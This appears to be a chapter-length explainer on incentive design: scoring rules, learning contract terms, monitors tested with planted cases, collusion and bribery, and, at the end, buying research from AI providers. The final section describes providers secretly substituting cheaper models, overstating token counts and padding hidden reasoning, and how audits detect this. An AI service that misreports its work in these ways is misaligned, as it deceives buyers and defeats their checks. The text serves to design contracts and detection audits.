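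The investor can restore honesty by changing the payments. The analyst wants the average of e^(−θs) to be as low as possible, where s is his payment. For each report, this average is a straight line in his belief, just as expected pay was for a risk-neutral agent. A rule is therefore proper for him if and only if these lines touch a concave curve from above, whereas before they touched a convex curve from below. If G is now the concave curve and g(r) is its slope at r, the rule pays:

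s(r, x) = −(1/θ) log[G(r) + g(r)(x − r)]

The investor can adjust the quadratic rule by treating each old payment as a percentage chance of winning 100, and paying the certain sum that the analyst would accept in place of that lottery. With θ at 0.023, payments of 93.75, 43.75 and 75 become 80.6, 21.8 and 48.8. The honest report is now worth as much to the analyst as a certain 57.1, while reporting 0.5 is worth 48.8.

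To make this adjustment, she has to know θ. If he is less risk averse than she thinks, the adjusted rule leads him to exaggerate his confidence.

If she doesn't know θ at all, she can use a match bonus. Liu and Saona prove that if a rule elicits honest reports at every degree of risk aversion and its payments depend on the report, it must pay one fixed sum when the outcome he called more likely occurs and a lower fixed sum when it doesn't. They allow small exceptions for reports of complete certainty. With only two possible sums, every agent wants the best chance of the larger one, whatever his attitude to risk. She learns only which outcome he thinks more likely, but that is enough to decide whether to invest when she stands to gain or lose the same amount.

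If she needs an exact probability, she can pay the analyst in chances of winning a fixed prize, an approach that Liu and Saona credit to Lambert (2011). If the quadratic rule sets those chances, an analyst who believes the probability is 0.75 has an 81.25% chance of winning if he reports it honestly and a 75% chance if he reports 0.5, so he is honest however much he dislikes risk. According to *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures*, Hossain and Okui tested a method that works for any attitude to risk and found that it produced better probabilities than the quadratic rule.

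Risk aversion can also make the analyst work harder or less hard. The thorough check makes his pay both higher and more predictable. With θ at 0.04, he would make it for a match bonus of about 20.2, which leaves the investor 21.8 instead of 17.5. But the more risk averse he is, the more he minds the remaining 10% chance of getting nothing. Once θ passes about 0.22, no match bonus will get him to make the thorough check. Liu and Saona find the same rise and fall in an example of their own, and they cite numerical work by Lindbeck and Weibull (2020) in which a principal can gain from hiring a risk-averse agent with limited liability.

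An investor who can charge a fee loses from the analyst's risk aversion, though only slightly here. She could get the full surplus of 33 with a risk-neutral analyst, but with θ at 0.04, the best combination of a fee and a match bonus for the thorough check gives her 32.1. She has to leave his pay uncertain to make him work, and he wants compensation for that risk. Liu and Saona credit Whitmeyer and Zhang with the general result that the principal can't reach the first best with a risk-averse agent.

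Liu and Saona also work out which rule gives the agent the strongest reason to study when every payment must lie between 0 and a cap. With two states, the concave curve is an upside-down V with its peak at the prior, so his pay depends only on the outcome and on whether his report is above or below the prior. If the prior is even, this is the match bonus again. If three projects in ten succeed, the cap is 100 and θ is 0.01, the rule pays:

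| Report | Project succeeds | Project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Above 0.3 | 100 | 45 |

The investor could instead pay 32 for correctly predicting failure, 100 for correctly predicting success and nothing for a wrong report. The analyst would still report honestly, but he would make the thorough check only if it cost him less than 21. Under the rule in the table, he would make it at any cost up to 32, but the investor's average payment would be 93 instead of 47. The table's rule therefore suits a teacher handing out marks much better than an investor spending her own money.

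### Learning the terms by hiring repeatedly

An investor with many similar projects can learn the analyst's costs by changing the terms and watching what he does. Chen and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called OSRL-UCB ("online scoring rule learning with upper confidence bound"). The algorithm requires the investor to see which study the analyst carries out, though in this example she could tell from honest reports, since only the thorough check leads to beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9.

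The principal starts with one rule for each study that she already knows will induce it, with some margin. Suppose the investor knows that a bonus of 12 buys the quick check and a bonus of 40 buys the thorough one. She then repeats four steps:

1. **Estimate the beliefs.** She uses only proper rules, so she can take the reports as honest. For each study, she counts how often each belief has come up and calculates a margin of error, which shrinks as the study is repeated.
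2. **Find the differences in cost.** When the analyst is indifferent between two studies, the difference in their costs equals the difference in his expected pay. She finds this point by binary search, trying the bonus halfway between one that buys the quick check and one that buys the thorough check. Bonuses of 26, 19, 22.5, 24.25 and 25.125 narrow the switch to between 24.25 and 25.125. The thorough check is right 20 percentage points more often, so a switch at 25 reveals a cost difference of 0.2 × 25, which is 5.
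3. **Solve an optimistic linear program.** For each study, she solves the earlier program for the cheapest payment, but relaxes its conditions and raises her expected gain by the margins of error. She then picks the study with the highest possible profit. If she was too optimistic about it, trying it will narrow the margins.
4. **Adjust the rule conservatively.** The optimistic rule may pay slightly too little to induce the study she wants. She therefore mixes in some of the rule that she knows will induce it. If the program suggests a bonus of 24.6, giving the known bonus of 40 a weight of 10% raises the offer to 26.1. If the analyst still chooses another study, she does a new binary search between the two rules.

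With several studies, she doesn't have to compare every pair. If the quick check costs 2 more than doing nothing and the thorough check costs 5 more than the quick one, the thorough check costs 7 more than doing nothing. The algorithm chooses the chain of comparisons with the smallest total uncertainty.

Chen and colleagues measure the algorithm by its regret, the total profit the principal loses compared with using the best rule from the start. Over T hirings, regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per hiring therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving the bound on that average takes eight times as many hirings. The regret bound also grows with the number of studies and possible observations, but not with the number of states.

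The conservative adjustment shrinks slowly. With three effort levels, Chen and colleagues' formula gives the known rule a weight of 100% for the first 27 hirings, 30% at the thousandth and 10% only at the 27,000th. That may be practical for an online platform that buys thousands of small forecasts, but hardly for an investor with ten projects a year. She could still use the binary search on its own. Nobody knows whether a better algorithm could beat T^(2/3) here. Zhu and co-authors (2022) proved that no algorithm can do so for a related contract problem, but their agent may have infinitely many actions.

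Chen and colleagues prove that the known starting rules are essential. Without them, if there are at least three studies and three possible beliefs, every algorithm has some case in which regret grows in proportion to T, so the average loss never disappears. This is because very few rules may induce the best study. For example, if the quick check cost 3.4 instead of 2, only match bonuses between 17 and 18 would induce it, and an investor who tried 10, 15, 20 and 25 would never see it. In the original example, she would never see the quick check if she tried only quadratic rules.

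Chen and colleagues give two ways to find the starting rules. The principal can try proper rules at random, which works if enough of them induce each study. Or she can offer the agent a share of her own payoff and vary the share, which works if each step up in effort adds less value per unit of cost than the last. The analyst's checks meet this condition because the quick check adds 20 for a cost of 2 and the thorough check adds another 20 for another 5, so a share of the investor's final sum could induce either check in the earlier example.

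Wang and colleagues study a principal who wants to find a good rule and doesn't mind what she loses while searching. In the fixed-confidence version, she chooses an acceptable error ε and a probability, and the algorithm runs until, with at least that probability, its rule's expected profit is within ε of the best rule's. In the fixed-budget version, she has a set number of hirings and wants to minimize the chance of missing that target.

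Wang and colleagues' bound on the number of hirings grows with 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ for Chen and colleagues' algorithm, so halving the error multiplies the bound by four instead of eight. The bound also grows much more slowly with the number of studies. With three studies, two signals and five possible beliefs, the leading factor falls from 5,832 to 15. Both bounds leave out constants and logarithms, so these aren't numbers of hirings. They also give a bound that depends on how much worse the other studies are than the best one. In the example, the quick check earns the investor 4.5 less than the thorough one and doing nothing earns her 17.5 less, so she needs far fewer trials to rule out doing nothing.

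Much less work covers several agents whose abilities are unknown. Chen and colleagues cite Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), who design a single-round rule for several agents when the principal doesn't know what they can learn. Wang and colleagues know of only one other study of learning by repeated hiring, by Cacciamani and co-authors (2023), which they say also deals mainly with regret.

### An agent who wants better terms next time

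Chen and colleagues assume that the agent is short-sighted, so he picks whatever pays best on the current project under the current rule. Wang and colleagues assume the same. An analyst who expects more work has a reason to behave differently, because his choices now determine what the investor offers him later. If he makes the quick check when the thorough one would pay slightly better, she concludes that the thorough check costs him more than it does.

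Suppose he pretends to need a bonus of 29 for the thorough check. The investor runs the same binary search as before, starting from 12 and 40.

| Trial | Bonus if he is short-sighted | He chooses | He nets | Bonus if he pretends | He chooses | He nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | Thorough | 16.4 | 26 | Quick | 16.2 |
| 2 | 19 | Quick | 11.3 | 33 | Thorough | 22.7 |
| 3 | 22.5 | Quick | 13.8 | 29.5 | Thorough | 19.6 |
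| 4 | 24.25 | Quick | 15.0 | 27.75 | Quick | 17.4 |
| 5 | 25.125 | Thorough | 15.6 | 28.625 | Quick | 18.0 |
| Afterwards | 25.125 | Thorough | 15.6 | 29.5 | Thorough | 19.6 |

He gives up only 0.2 on the first trial and is better off on the second. Even a small chance of being rehired makes this sacrifice worthwhile. The investor ends up with 13.45 per project instead of 17.4, barely more than the 13 she would have made by offering a safe bonus of 30 from the start.

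The analyst can easily manipulate the search because it looks for the point where he is indifferent, and near that point he loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong study. For each unit by which he overstates the bonus he needs, he gives up at most 0.2 on a trial and gains 0.9 on each later project. If he seems to need more than 30, the investor does better to buy the quick check for 10. But if he also exaggerates the cost of the quick check, he can push the bonus for the thorough check up to about 44, where the investor makes almost nothing.

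Neither paper's guarantees cover such an agent. Chen and colleagues cite a paper by Haghtalab and others (2022) on learning in Stackelberg games with agents who look ahead, but they don't extend their own algorithm to that case. For now, the T^(2/3) bound is best read as applying to agents who won't return, or whose share of a large market is too small to influence their own future terms.

An investor with several analysts can reduce the problem by basing each one's terms on the others' responses. If their costs are similar, she still learns what the thorough check costs, and no analyst can raise his own bonus by holding out. She must also keep them from colluding, since they would all gain if they all pretended to need 29. If she has only one analyst and a long relationship with him, she may do better to commit at the start to a safe bonus or a menu that she won't revise, because he then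 gains nothing by pretending.

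## Hiring someone to monitor

Suppose the investor buys a company and hires a monitor to check its invoices for fraud. The monitor gathers information, as the analyst did, but his work is harder to reward. An honest monitor will almost always report that nothing is wrong, and one who never reads the invoices can report the same. Good monitoring also deters fraud, so the better he does his job, the fewer frauds there are for him to find and be paid for.

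### An example with invoices

One percent of invoices are fraudulent. Inspecting an invoice costs the monitor $1. Inspection catches 90% of frauds and never raises a false alarm. The investor investigates every invoice the monitor flags, so she finds out whether he was right, but she never checks the ones he passes.

With a prior this uneven, a match bonus would be very expensive even if she could learn the truth about every invoice. Inspecting raises the share of correct reports only from 99% to 99.9%, so she would have to pay him 111 on almost every invoice.

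Suppose a principal pays an agent 50 for each fraudulent invoice he catches. If 1% of invoices are fraudulent and an inspection detects fraud 90% of the time, each inspection earns him an average of 0.01 × 0.9 × 50 = 0.45, which is less than the 1 it costs him. Now suppose she adds fake frauds, about two in every hundred invoices, and pays him for catching those too. About 3% of the invoices he sees are then fraudulent, so an inspection earns him an average of 1.35, or 0.35 after its cost.

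This still isn't enough, because he could flag every invoice without reading any and earn 0.03 × 50 = 1.5. To prevent this, she has to charge him f for each false alarm, with f large enough that 1.5 − 0.97f is at most 0.35, which means at least about 1.19.

| What the monitor does | 1% fraudulent, no charge | 3% fraudulent, no charge | 3% fraudulent, charge of 1.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything unread | 0 | 0 | 0 |
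| Inspects | −0.55 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Flags everything unread | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.35 |

Because the monitor has limited liability, she can only take the charge out of money she already owes him. If she settles after each invoice, she must add a base fee of 1.19, which brings her average payment to 2.54. She pays much less if she settles after every thousand invoices and takes the charges out of his bonuses. A monitor who flagged all thousand would earn about 1,500 in bonuses and lose about 1,150 in charges, so she would hardly ever need the base fee.

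The investor could also add no test cases and raise the bonus to just over 111. The bonus would then cover the monitor's cost of inspecting, and she would pay about 1 per invoice on average. With test cases in the pile, a bonus of 37 would be enough, and her average cost would be the same. In this example, test cases keep the bonus small and stop it from depending on how much fraud there is, but they don't make monitoring cheaper. If fraud fell to 0.1%, a monitor without test cases would need a bonus of over 1,100, and the investor would have to know that fraud had fallen. A bonus that large might also tempt him to forge an invoice and catch it himself.

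Test cases must be common enough to keep the monitor inspecting even if he deters all real fraud. With no real fraud to find and a bonus of 50, two fakes in every hundred invoices would earn him only 0.9 per inspection on average, and he would stop reading. The investor needs fakes to make up a little over 2.2% of the invoices.

### Rahman's secret test

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) gives the general theory of such tests for a monitor whose observations are private and take effort. An earlier working paper (Rahman 2010) illustrates the idea with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check every night whether the money in the till matches the bills. As with the analyst, neither a flat wage nor a bonus for one particular answer gives Bob a reason to do the work.

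In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till herself on some nights. She pays Bob on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. He can't know which report will earn his wage until he has counted.

Suppose counting costs Bob 1 and Ann takes money one night in ten. This is like the earlier example with an uneven prior, except that Ann has chosen the prior herself. A single wage for any correct report would have to be at least 10. Two different bonuses work better: 10 for correctly reporting a mismatch and 1.11 for correctly reporting none. Bob then earns 1 on average from either guess and 2 from counting, and the extra 1 is just enough to cover the cost of counting.

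Rahman's formal example has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson, and effort costs each of them 1. The principal secretly tells Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise. Separately, she asks Robinson to monitor with probability σ. When Robinson monitors, she pays him only if his report matches what she told Friday to do:

- 1/μ if she told Friday to work and Robinson reports that he worked;
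- 1/(1 − μ) if she told Friday to shirk and Robinson reports that he shirked.

She pays Friday 1/σ if she told him to work, asked Robinson to monitor, and hears from Robinson that Friday worked.

If μ is 90% and σ is 10%, Friday earns 10 when Robinson confirms his work, and Robinson earns 1.11 or 10. The principal would prefer Friday always to work and Robinson never to spend effort on checking. She can get as close to this ideal as she likes, but the payments grow as she gets closer. If μ is 99% and σ is 1%, the largest payments are 100. A ceiling on payments therefore limits how close she can get. She can't reach the ideal, because if Friday always worked, Robinson would know what to report without looking. Rahman calls an outcome that she can approach in this way "virtually enforceable".

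When she tells Friday to shirk as a test, she loses the work he would have done. Rahman suggests avoiding this by asking him for a harmless change instead, such as wearing socks of a different colour. But this works only if Robinson has to watch Friday's work to notice his socks.

### Who checks the monitor's checker

Rahman takes his title from a 1972 article by Alchian and Demsetz, who argued that the monitor should own whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. Rahman objects that Robinson, the monitor, would then be paying the wage of Friday, the worker, out of his own money, so he would gain nothing by verifying Friday's work once it was done.

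Rahman shows how a principal can make monitoring work without hiring a second monitor, who would need monitoring too. If a monitor's departure from his instructions changes the pattern of reports in some situation that the principal can create, she can create that situation occasionally and set the payments to deter the departure. If it never changes the pattern, whatever anyone else does, it detects shirking as well as the monitoring she asked for, so she can allow it. The monitor might then want to depart from this new behaviour too, but he has finitely many choices, so the chain must end. Rahman proves that the principal can get as close as she likes to an outcome, whatever the agents' preferences, exactly when, for every departure from that outcome, some behaviour by the others would reveal it. She doesn't need to be able to detect every departure from the monitoring itself.

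### What the test requires

Ann needs to commit to paying according to what she actually did. Once Bob has reported a mismatch, she can avoid paying him by claiming that she never touched the till. She should therefore record her choice before he reports, perhaps in a sealed note that someone else holds. An earlier version of the paper, Rahman (2009), assumes that a disinterested mediator, or a machine, gives the instructions in confidence and can later prove what they were. Rahman also describes an arrangement without a mediator, in which the worker, Friday, decides at random whether to work and reports his choice, and the monitor, Robinson, is paid according to whether their reports agree. Friday must then be exactly indifferent between working and shirking, so small errors in the payments can make the arrangement fail.

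The investor must also keep running the tests. She pays the monitor 50 for every fake he catches and recovers nothing, so she would like to stop planting fakes while he believes she still plants them. She probably couldn't fool him for long, because he expects to catch about 27 frauds in a thousand invoices and would catch about nine without the fakes.

Real violations create another problem for the simple version of Bob's contract. If a waiter steals on a night when Ann took nothing, and Bob honestly reports a mismatch, Bob loses his wage for doing what she hired him to do. Ann knows she didn't take the money, so she can infer from his report that something may be wrong. She should count the till herself on such nights and pay him if he was right.

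### Why not do the checking yourself

The investor could read the invoices herself instead of hiring a supervisor to do it. Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, compares these two arrangements when the principal and the supervisor are equally good at monitoring and neither can commit to doing it. He finds that delegation is profitable because it lets the principal regulate incentives better and commit to a wider range of wages. He calls these the incentive effect and the commitment effect.

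The invoices illustrate both effects. Suppose there are no test cases, a fraudulent invoice costs the investor 60, and clerks commit more fraud when they expect nobody to check. If she reads the invoices herself, at a cost of 1 each, checking is worthwhile only when more than 1.85% are fraudulent. The clerks know this, so fraud settles at about that level. If she instead offers a monitor 200 per catch, which is more than a single fraud costs her, he will read the invoices whenever the rate is above 0.56%. Fraud then settles at about that rate, less than a third of the earlier level, while each inspection still costs her about 1. She would never inspect at that rate herself, because each inspection directly saves her only 0.30.

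To see the commitment effect, suppose the principal promises the clerks a bonus for a clean record and does the checking herself. If only she sees the results, she can avoid paying the bonus by claiming to have found an error. A monitor who doesn't pay the bonus has no such reason to lie. Rahman points out that Strausz treats the findings as hard evidence, which a monitor can't misreport. If the monitor can invent his findings, the principal also needs something like the secret test.

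Mookherjee's *Delegation as Commitment* makes a related argument about tax audits. In his model, the government can commit only to the broad totals of its audit policy, because outsiders can't verify how it allocates its audit budget in detail. If it hands authority over the audits to a manager and pays him according to those totals, it can do as well as if it could commit to every detail. It can't do this if it commits to the totals but runs the audits itself.

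### When the monitor takes a bribe

A monitor who catches a clerk can take a bribe not to report him. Suppose the clerk loses 200 if reported and the monitor's bonus is 50. Any bribe between 50 and 200 then leaves both better off. Raising the bonus above 200 would stop such bribes, but the two could then stage a fraud and share the reward. Collusion therefore limits the reward the investor can offer. Strausz derives a similar limit from collusion, and concludes that it weakens the commitment effect but that the incentive effect keeps delegation profitable. The same is true here, since a reward of 200 is far more than the 60 the investor would save by catching a fraud herself.

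Ordinary test cases don't prevent bribery. Nobody offers a bribe to protect a fake invoice planted as a test, so a monitor who is offered a bribe knows the fraud is real. The investor would have to plant bribes as well. Rahman describes police departments that did something similar, dropping wallets of marked money near randomly chosen patrol officers and setting up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would sell them protection.

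Rahman concedes that his contract is vulnerable to collusion. If Friday tells Robinson what the principal told him to do, Robinson can collect his pay without looking. Rahman gives different payments that remove Friday's reason to tell Robinson the truth for free, but they can't stop Robinson from buying the information. He says the principal can deter this too if there is a second worker. In the invoice example, whoever forges the test invoices could sell the monitor a list of them, so as few people as possible should know which invoices are tests.

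The investor can also make bribery harder by hiding the size of the monitor's bonus. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, show that a principal can gain by randomising the monitor's incentives and telling only the monitor the result. Suppose the bonus is always 150. A clerk who would lose 200 offers 150, and the monitor accepts. Now suppose the bonus is 50 one time in three and 150 otherwise, and the clerk can't tell which. If he offers 50, he pays 50 one time in three and loses 200 the other two, which costs him 150 on average. An offer of 150 always works, so it costs him the same. Fraud is as unattractive to him as before, but the average bonus has fallen from 150 to 117. Ortner and Chassang warn that whether random incentives are best depends on what the parties already know about each other.

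The timing of the monitor's appointment can also matter. In *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, Angelucci and Russo (2012) study a supervisor whose information nobody can verify and who can make side deals with the agent both before and after the agent acts. They find that he is useful only if the principal appoints him before the agent acts.

Preventing collusion between the supervisor and the agent is not always best. *Collusion and Renegotiation in a Principal-Supervisor-Agent Relationship* (a 1995 discussion paper) starts from the standard result that some optimal contract prevents collusion, but notes that such a contract is wasteful once the work is done, so the parties will want to change it. If they can change it, the best contract sometimes leads the supervisor and the agent to collude.

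A clerk might also threaten the monitor instead of paying him. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) is about this problem. If the investor acts only when the monitor reports something, the clerk knows whom to blame. The investor can partly protect the monitor by also investigating a few invoices that he passed.

### How people respond to planted cases

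Test cases are common. Rahman's examples include mystery shoppers and covert tests of airport inspectors. Another is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, where requesters include images of known quality among those that workers judge. Most of the experiments come from psychologists studying visual search, who have found that people miss rare targets even when they aren't trying to avoid work. This is a second reason to plant test cases.

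Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target was cut from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of them. Part of the reason is that people become more willing to say that no target is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, searchers answer "absent" faster and look at fewer objects in each image.

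Targets are even rarer in real screening. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, breast screening in North America is likely to find three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing these misses, and only one worked. According to Chen and Howe, people searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target, interrupted by ten blocks of 40 bags, half of which contained one. People received feedback only in those blocks. They then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they also raised more false alarms, so they were no better at telling a target from a harmless object. In two later studies, one with cytologists and one with professional baggage screeners, similar blocks did improve that ability.

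The planted cases also have to resemble the real ones. In another of Wolfe's experiments, including a water bottle in 44% of trials did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

Chen and Howe tested whether planted cases could replace a second reader in breast screening. They had one person view each image instead of two, and used the time saved to add images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The observers knew about the added images and got feedback on them. In the first experiment, which used letters hidden in visual noise, they spent an average of 22.8 seconds on an image before saying it held no target, up from 13.5. The hit rate probably rose, but so did false alarms. A second experiment with more realistic shapes gave similar results, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

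That result is discouraging, but the comparison was with a system that already had two readers, and only 13 observers in each experiment tried both systems. They also earned a flat $15 an hour, so the study can't show how people would respond if their pay depended on the planted cases. The longer search times suggest that test cases can increase effort. The extra false alarms are a good reason for charging the monitor for each one, as in the invoice example.

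If frequency and reward both affect how hard people look, the investor needs to know which has more influence. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* finds that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal across targets than when they were equal, but that frequency had the stronger effect when the two conflicted. In the invoice example, a rational monitor had the same reason to inspect with a bonus of 111 and no fakes as with a bonus of 37 and fakes, but a human monitor would probably look harder with the fakes.

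### Planted images at airports

Many airports plant fake threats on a large scale. Their X-ray machines add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of real bags and show the screener afterwards whether he caught them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport, and figures of about 80% to 90% from earlier studies. Under EU rules, many airports send screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate for remedial training, and these screeners must pass a test before they return to work.

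A high score on planted images may not mean a high score on real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the planted images, and the screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats that the system had added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in bags. If screeners caught all the flawed or unrealistic images, an overall hit rate of 88% would mean that they caught only 82% of the rest.

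The damage to incentives could be greater than that. Suppose the invoice monitor can recognise 34% of the fakes at a glance. He flags those without inspecting them, and inspecting one of the remaining invoices earns him only about 1.05, barely more than its cost. If real fraud then fell even slightly, he would stop inspecting but still catch a third of the test cases. The investor should therefore compare his results on her most convincing and most obvious fakes, and be suspicious if he catches only the obvious ones.

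## Buying research from the provider of an AI agent

Instead of hiring an analyst, the investor could buy the report from a company that runs an AI agent. The agent in the economic sense is then the company, because it collects the payment and decides which model to run and how much computation to spend. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) acknowledges that treating an AI agent as a profit-seeker partly conflates it with its provider. (The next section covers how models themselves respond to rewards.)

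The buyer sees only the finished report, so the provider can charge her for one model and run a cheaper one, which is known as model substitution. Providers have a strong temptation to do this because the cheaper model is often nearly as good. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) uses benchmark figures in which GPT-5 fixes 65% of a set of software bugs, while GPT-5 mini fixes 59.8% at about an eighth of the cost. A buyer would need to see several hundred attempts to tell those two success rates apart reliably.

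### What flat prices and token bills reward

A flat price works like the analyst's flat fee. The provider gains by using a cheaper model and less computation, and only the risk of losing the customer discourages it from doing so. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of public price lists, in which 16 of the 29 products from AI companies with public prices were subscriptions with a usage quota. A quota limits how much the buyer can ask for, but it doesn't oblige the provider to spend any particular amount on each answer.

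Many providers instead bill by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of a word. The provider then earns more by processing more text. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, point out that this rewards wordy answers and needless reasoning about simple problems. The provider also still has a reason to substitute a cheaper model, because its tokens cost less to produce and sell for the same price. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) likewise finds that providers have an incentive to choose the amount of computation strategically.

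A provider can inflate the token count by reporting that the same text was split into more tokens than the model used. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a provider can overcharge significantly this way without raising suspicion. Charging by the character removes this incentive, but not the incentive to produce longer answers. Buyers also pay for reasoning tokens they never see. *CoIn* (2025) describes how a provider could pad the reasoning with random or repeated text, and proposes an audit that checks both the number of hidden tokens and their relevance to the answer.

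If the buyer pays for results, the provider bears the cost of every token and has no reason to pad the work. But both parties must be able to recognise the result, and a research report has no obvious moment of success. Gupta found this kind of pricing only in customer service, where Intercom's Fin, for example, charges $0.99 for each conversation it resolves.

### How large a share to offer

Sreenivas and Larson work out how much to pay for results when the provider secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens. They measure quality as the percentage of questions answered correctly. The buyer promises the provider a share α of the value of that quality, and each percentage point is worth 1 to her. A model that uses x tokens reaches a quality of

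q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

where M is the model's ceiling and k is how quickly it gets there. Each extra token adds less than the one before. If a token costs c, the provider keeps going until its share of the next token's benefit has fallen to c. This gives four results:

- The provider does no work unless α exceeds τ = c/(Mk), which Sreenivas and Larson call the activation threshold.
- Above the threshold, it uses ln(α/τ)/k tokens and reaches a quality of M(1 − τ/α).
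- Its profit is M[α − τ − τ ln(α/τ)].
- The buyer keeps M(1 − α)(1 − τ/α). This is largest when α = √τ, where she keeps M(1 − √τ)².

Suppose the cheaper model has a ceiling of 60 and a threshold of 0.04, while the better one has a ceiling of 90 and a threshold of 0.09. If the provider had only the cheaper model, the buyer would do best to offer a share of 0.2, and she would keep 38.4. If it had only the better one, she would offer 0.3 and keep 44.1. But the provider has both, and at a share of 0.3 it makes more with the cheaper model (10.8) than with the better one (9.1).

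| Share offered | Model the provider runs | Quality | Provider's profit | Buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Cheaper | 48.0 | 5.7 | 38.4 |
| 0.3 | Cheaper | 52.0 | 10.8 | 36.4 |
| Just under 0.416 | Cheaper | 54.2 | 16.9 | 31.7 |
| 0.416 | Better | 70.5 | 16.9 | 41.2 |
| 0.5 | Better | 73.8 | 23.0 | 36.9 |

The provider switches to the better model at a share of about 0.416, where the two models are equally profitable. That share is the buyer's best offer and leaves her with 41.2. If the provider had needed a share above about 0.473 to switch, she would have done better to offer 0.2 and accept the cheaper model.

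Running the better model efficiently produces a total surplus of 62.4. The buyer could collect all of it by selling the provider the full value of its work for that amount, as the investor could sell her project to the analyst, but limited liability rules this out. Sreenivas and Larson show that adding a fixed payment to the share doesn't help the buyer.

Token counts are a poor guide to how much the provider has spent. If k is 0.001 for both models, the provider's token use falls from about 2,340 just before the switch to about 1,530 just after it, while its costs more than double, from 5.6 to 12.4.

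Reasoning models often use many tokens before they can answer anything correctly. Sreenivas and Larson call this burn-in. These tokens cost more on the better model, so burn-in can delay the switch. In the example, a burn-in of 200 tokens on each model would move the switch to 0.482, where the buyer would keep only 37.9, so she would go back to offering 0.2.

The provider doesn't always need a larger share to run the better model. If the better model has a lower activation threshold than the cheaper one and there is no burn-in, the provider runs it at every share that induces any work. With several models, the provider may never run one of the middle ones, whatever its share.

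### How close the learning agents came

Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curve to six small models that anyone can download, using 2,962 mathematics problems from MATH and 12,032 multiple-choice questions on many subjects from MMLU-Pro. The curve explained at least 98% of the variation in accuracy across token budgets, but the models differed a lot. On MATH, the larger Llama model had a ceiling of 82% and a burn-in of 177 tokens, compared with 92% and 1,009 tokens for the larger DeepSeek model.

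A learning algorithm then took the provider's place for 2,000 rounds. In each round it was given a random share, picked one of two models and one of 21 token budgets, and earned that share of the accuracy on 16 questions, minus the cost of the tokens. The table covers pairs of models from the same family and compares the share at which the algorithm learned to switch with the predicted share.

| Pair of models | MATH, predicted | MATH, learned | MMLU-Pro, predicted | MMLU-Pro, learned |
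|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek R1, 1.5B and 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Gemma 4, E2B and E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 | 0.339 | 0.286 |

Across both sets of questions, the formula predicted a switch in ten pairings, and the learned switch was always within 16% of the prediction. In the other four pairings, the algorithm correctly learned to use one model throughout. A second algorithm played the buyer for 3,000 rounds, choosing among 21 shares, and ended close to the theoretically best share.

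The formula did well, but even errors of this size matter to a buyer. In the worked example, raising the share by 10% to be safe would leave her with 39.2. Raising it by 15% would leave her with 38.1, which is less than she could get from the cheaper model. Sreenivas and Larson also set the token costs themselves, mostly at levels that would produce a switch, so the experiments don't show how often real prices would produce one. The buyer's algorithm also faced a provider that had finished learning, while a real provider might hold out for better terms, as the analyst did when he pretended to need a larger bonus.

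### Checking which model ran

The buyer may do much better by verifying the model and paying for tokens. Suppose the provider in the worked example charges 0.01 per token for the better model, which costs it 0.0081 per token to run, while the cheaper model costs it 0.0024. The buyer sets a limit of 2,200 tokens, beyond which extra quality isn't worth the price, and pays 22.

Under the token bill, the buyer gets a quality of 80 and keeps 58 if the provider runs the better model. If the provider secretly runs the cheaper one, she gets 53.4 and keeps 31.4, while the provider's profit rises from 4.2 to 16.7. She therefore prefers the token bill to a share of 0.416 if she thinks the chance of getting the better model is above about 37%. This depends on competition keeping the price near cost. But the token bill requires no measure of quality, which is a considerable advantage when she is buying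 research.

Test questions with known answers can expose a complete substitution fairly quickly. If the two models' accuracies are 80% and 53%, about 25 questions are enough to catch it nine times in ten, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the provider sends only one request in five to the cheaper model, the buyer needs about 520 questions. Like the monitor's test cases, the questions must resemble the real ones.

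Statistical tests of the wording may need fewer queries. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that looks for individual responses that are unusual for the advertised model. Partial substitution leaves some of these, whereas the changes honest providers make, for instance through hidden instructions or settings that control randomness, tend to shift all the responses. The paper reports that the test detects low rates of substitution with a small number of queries.

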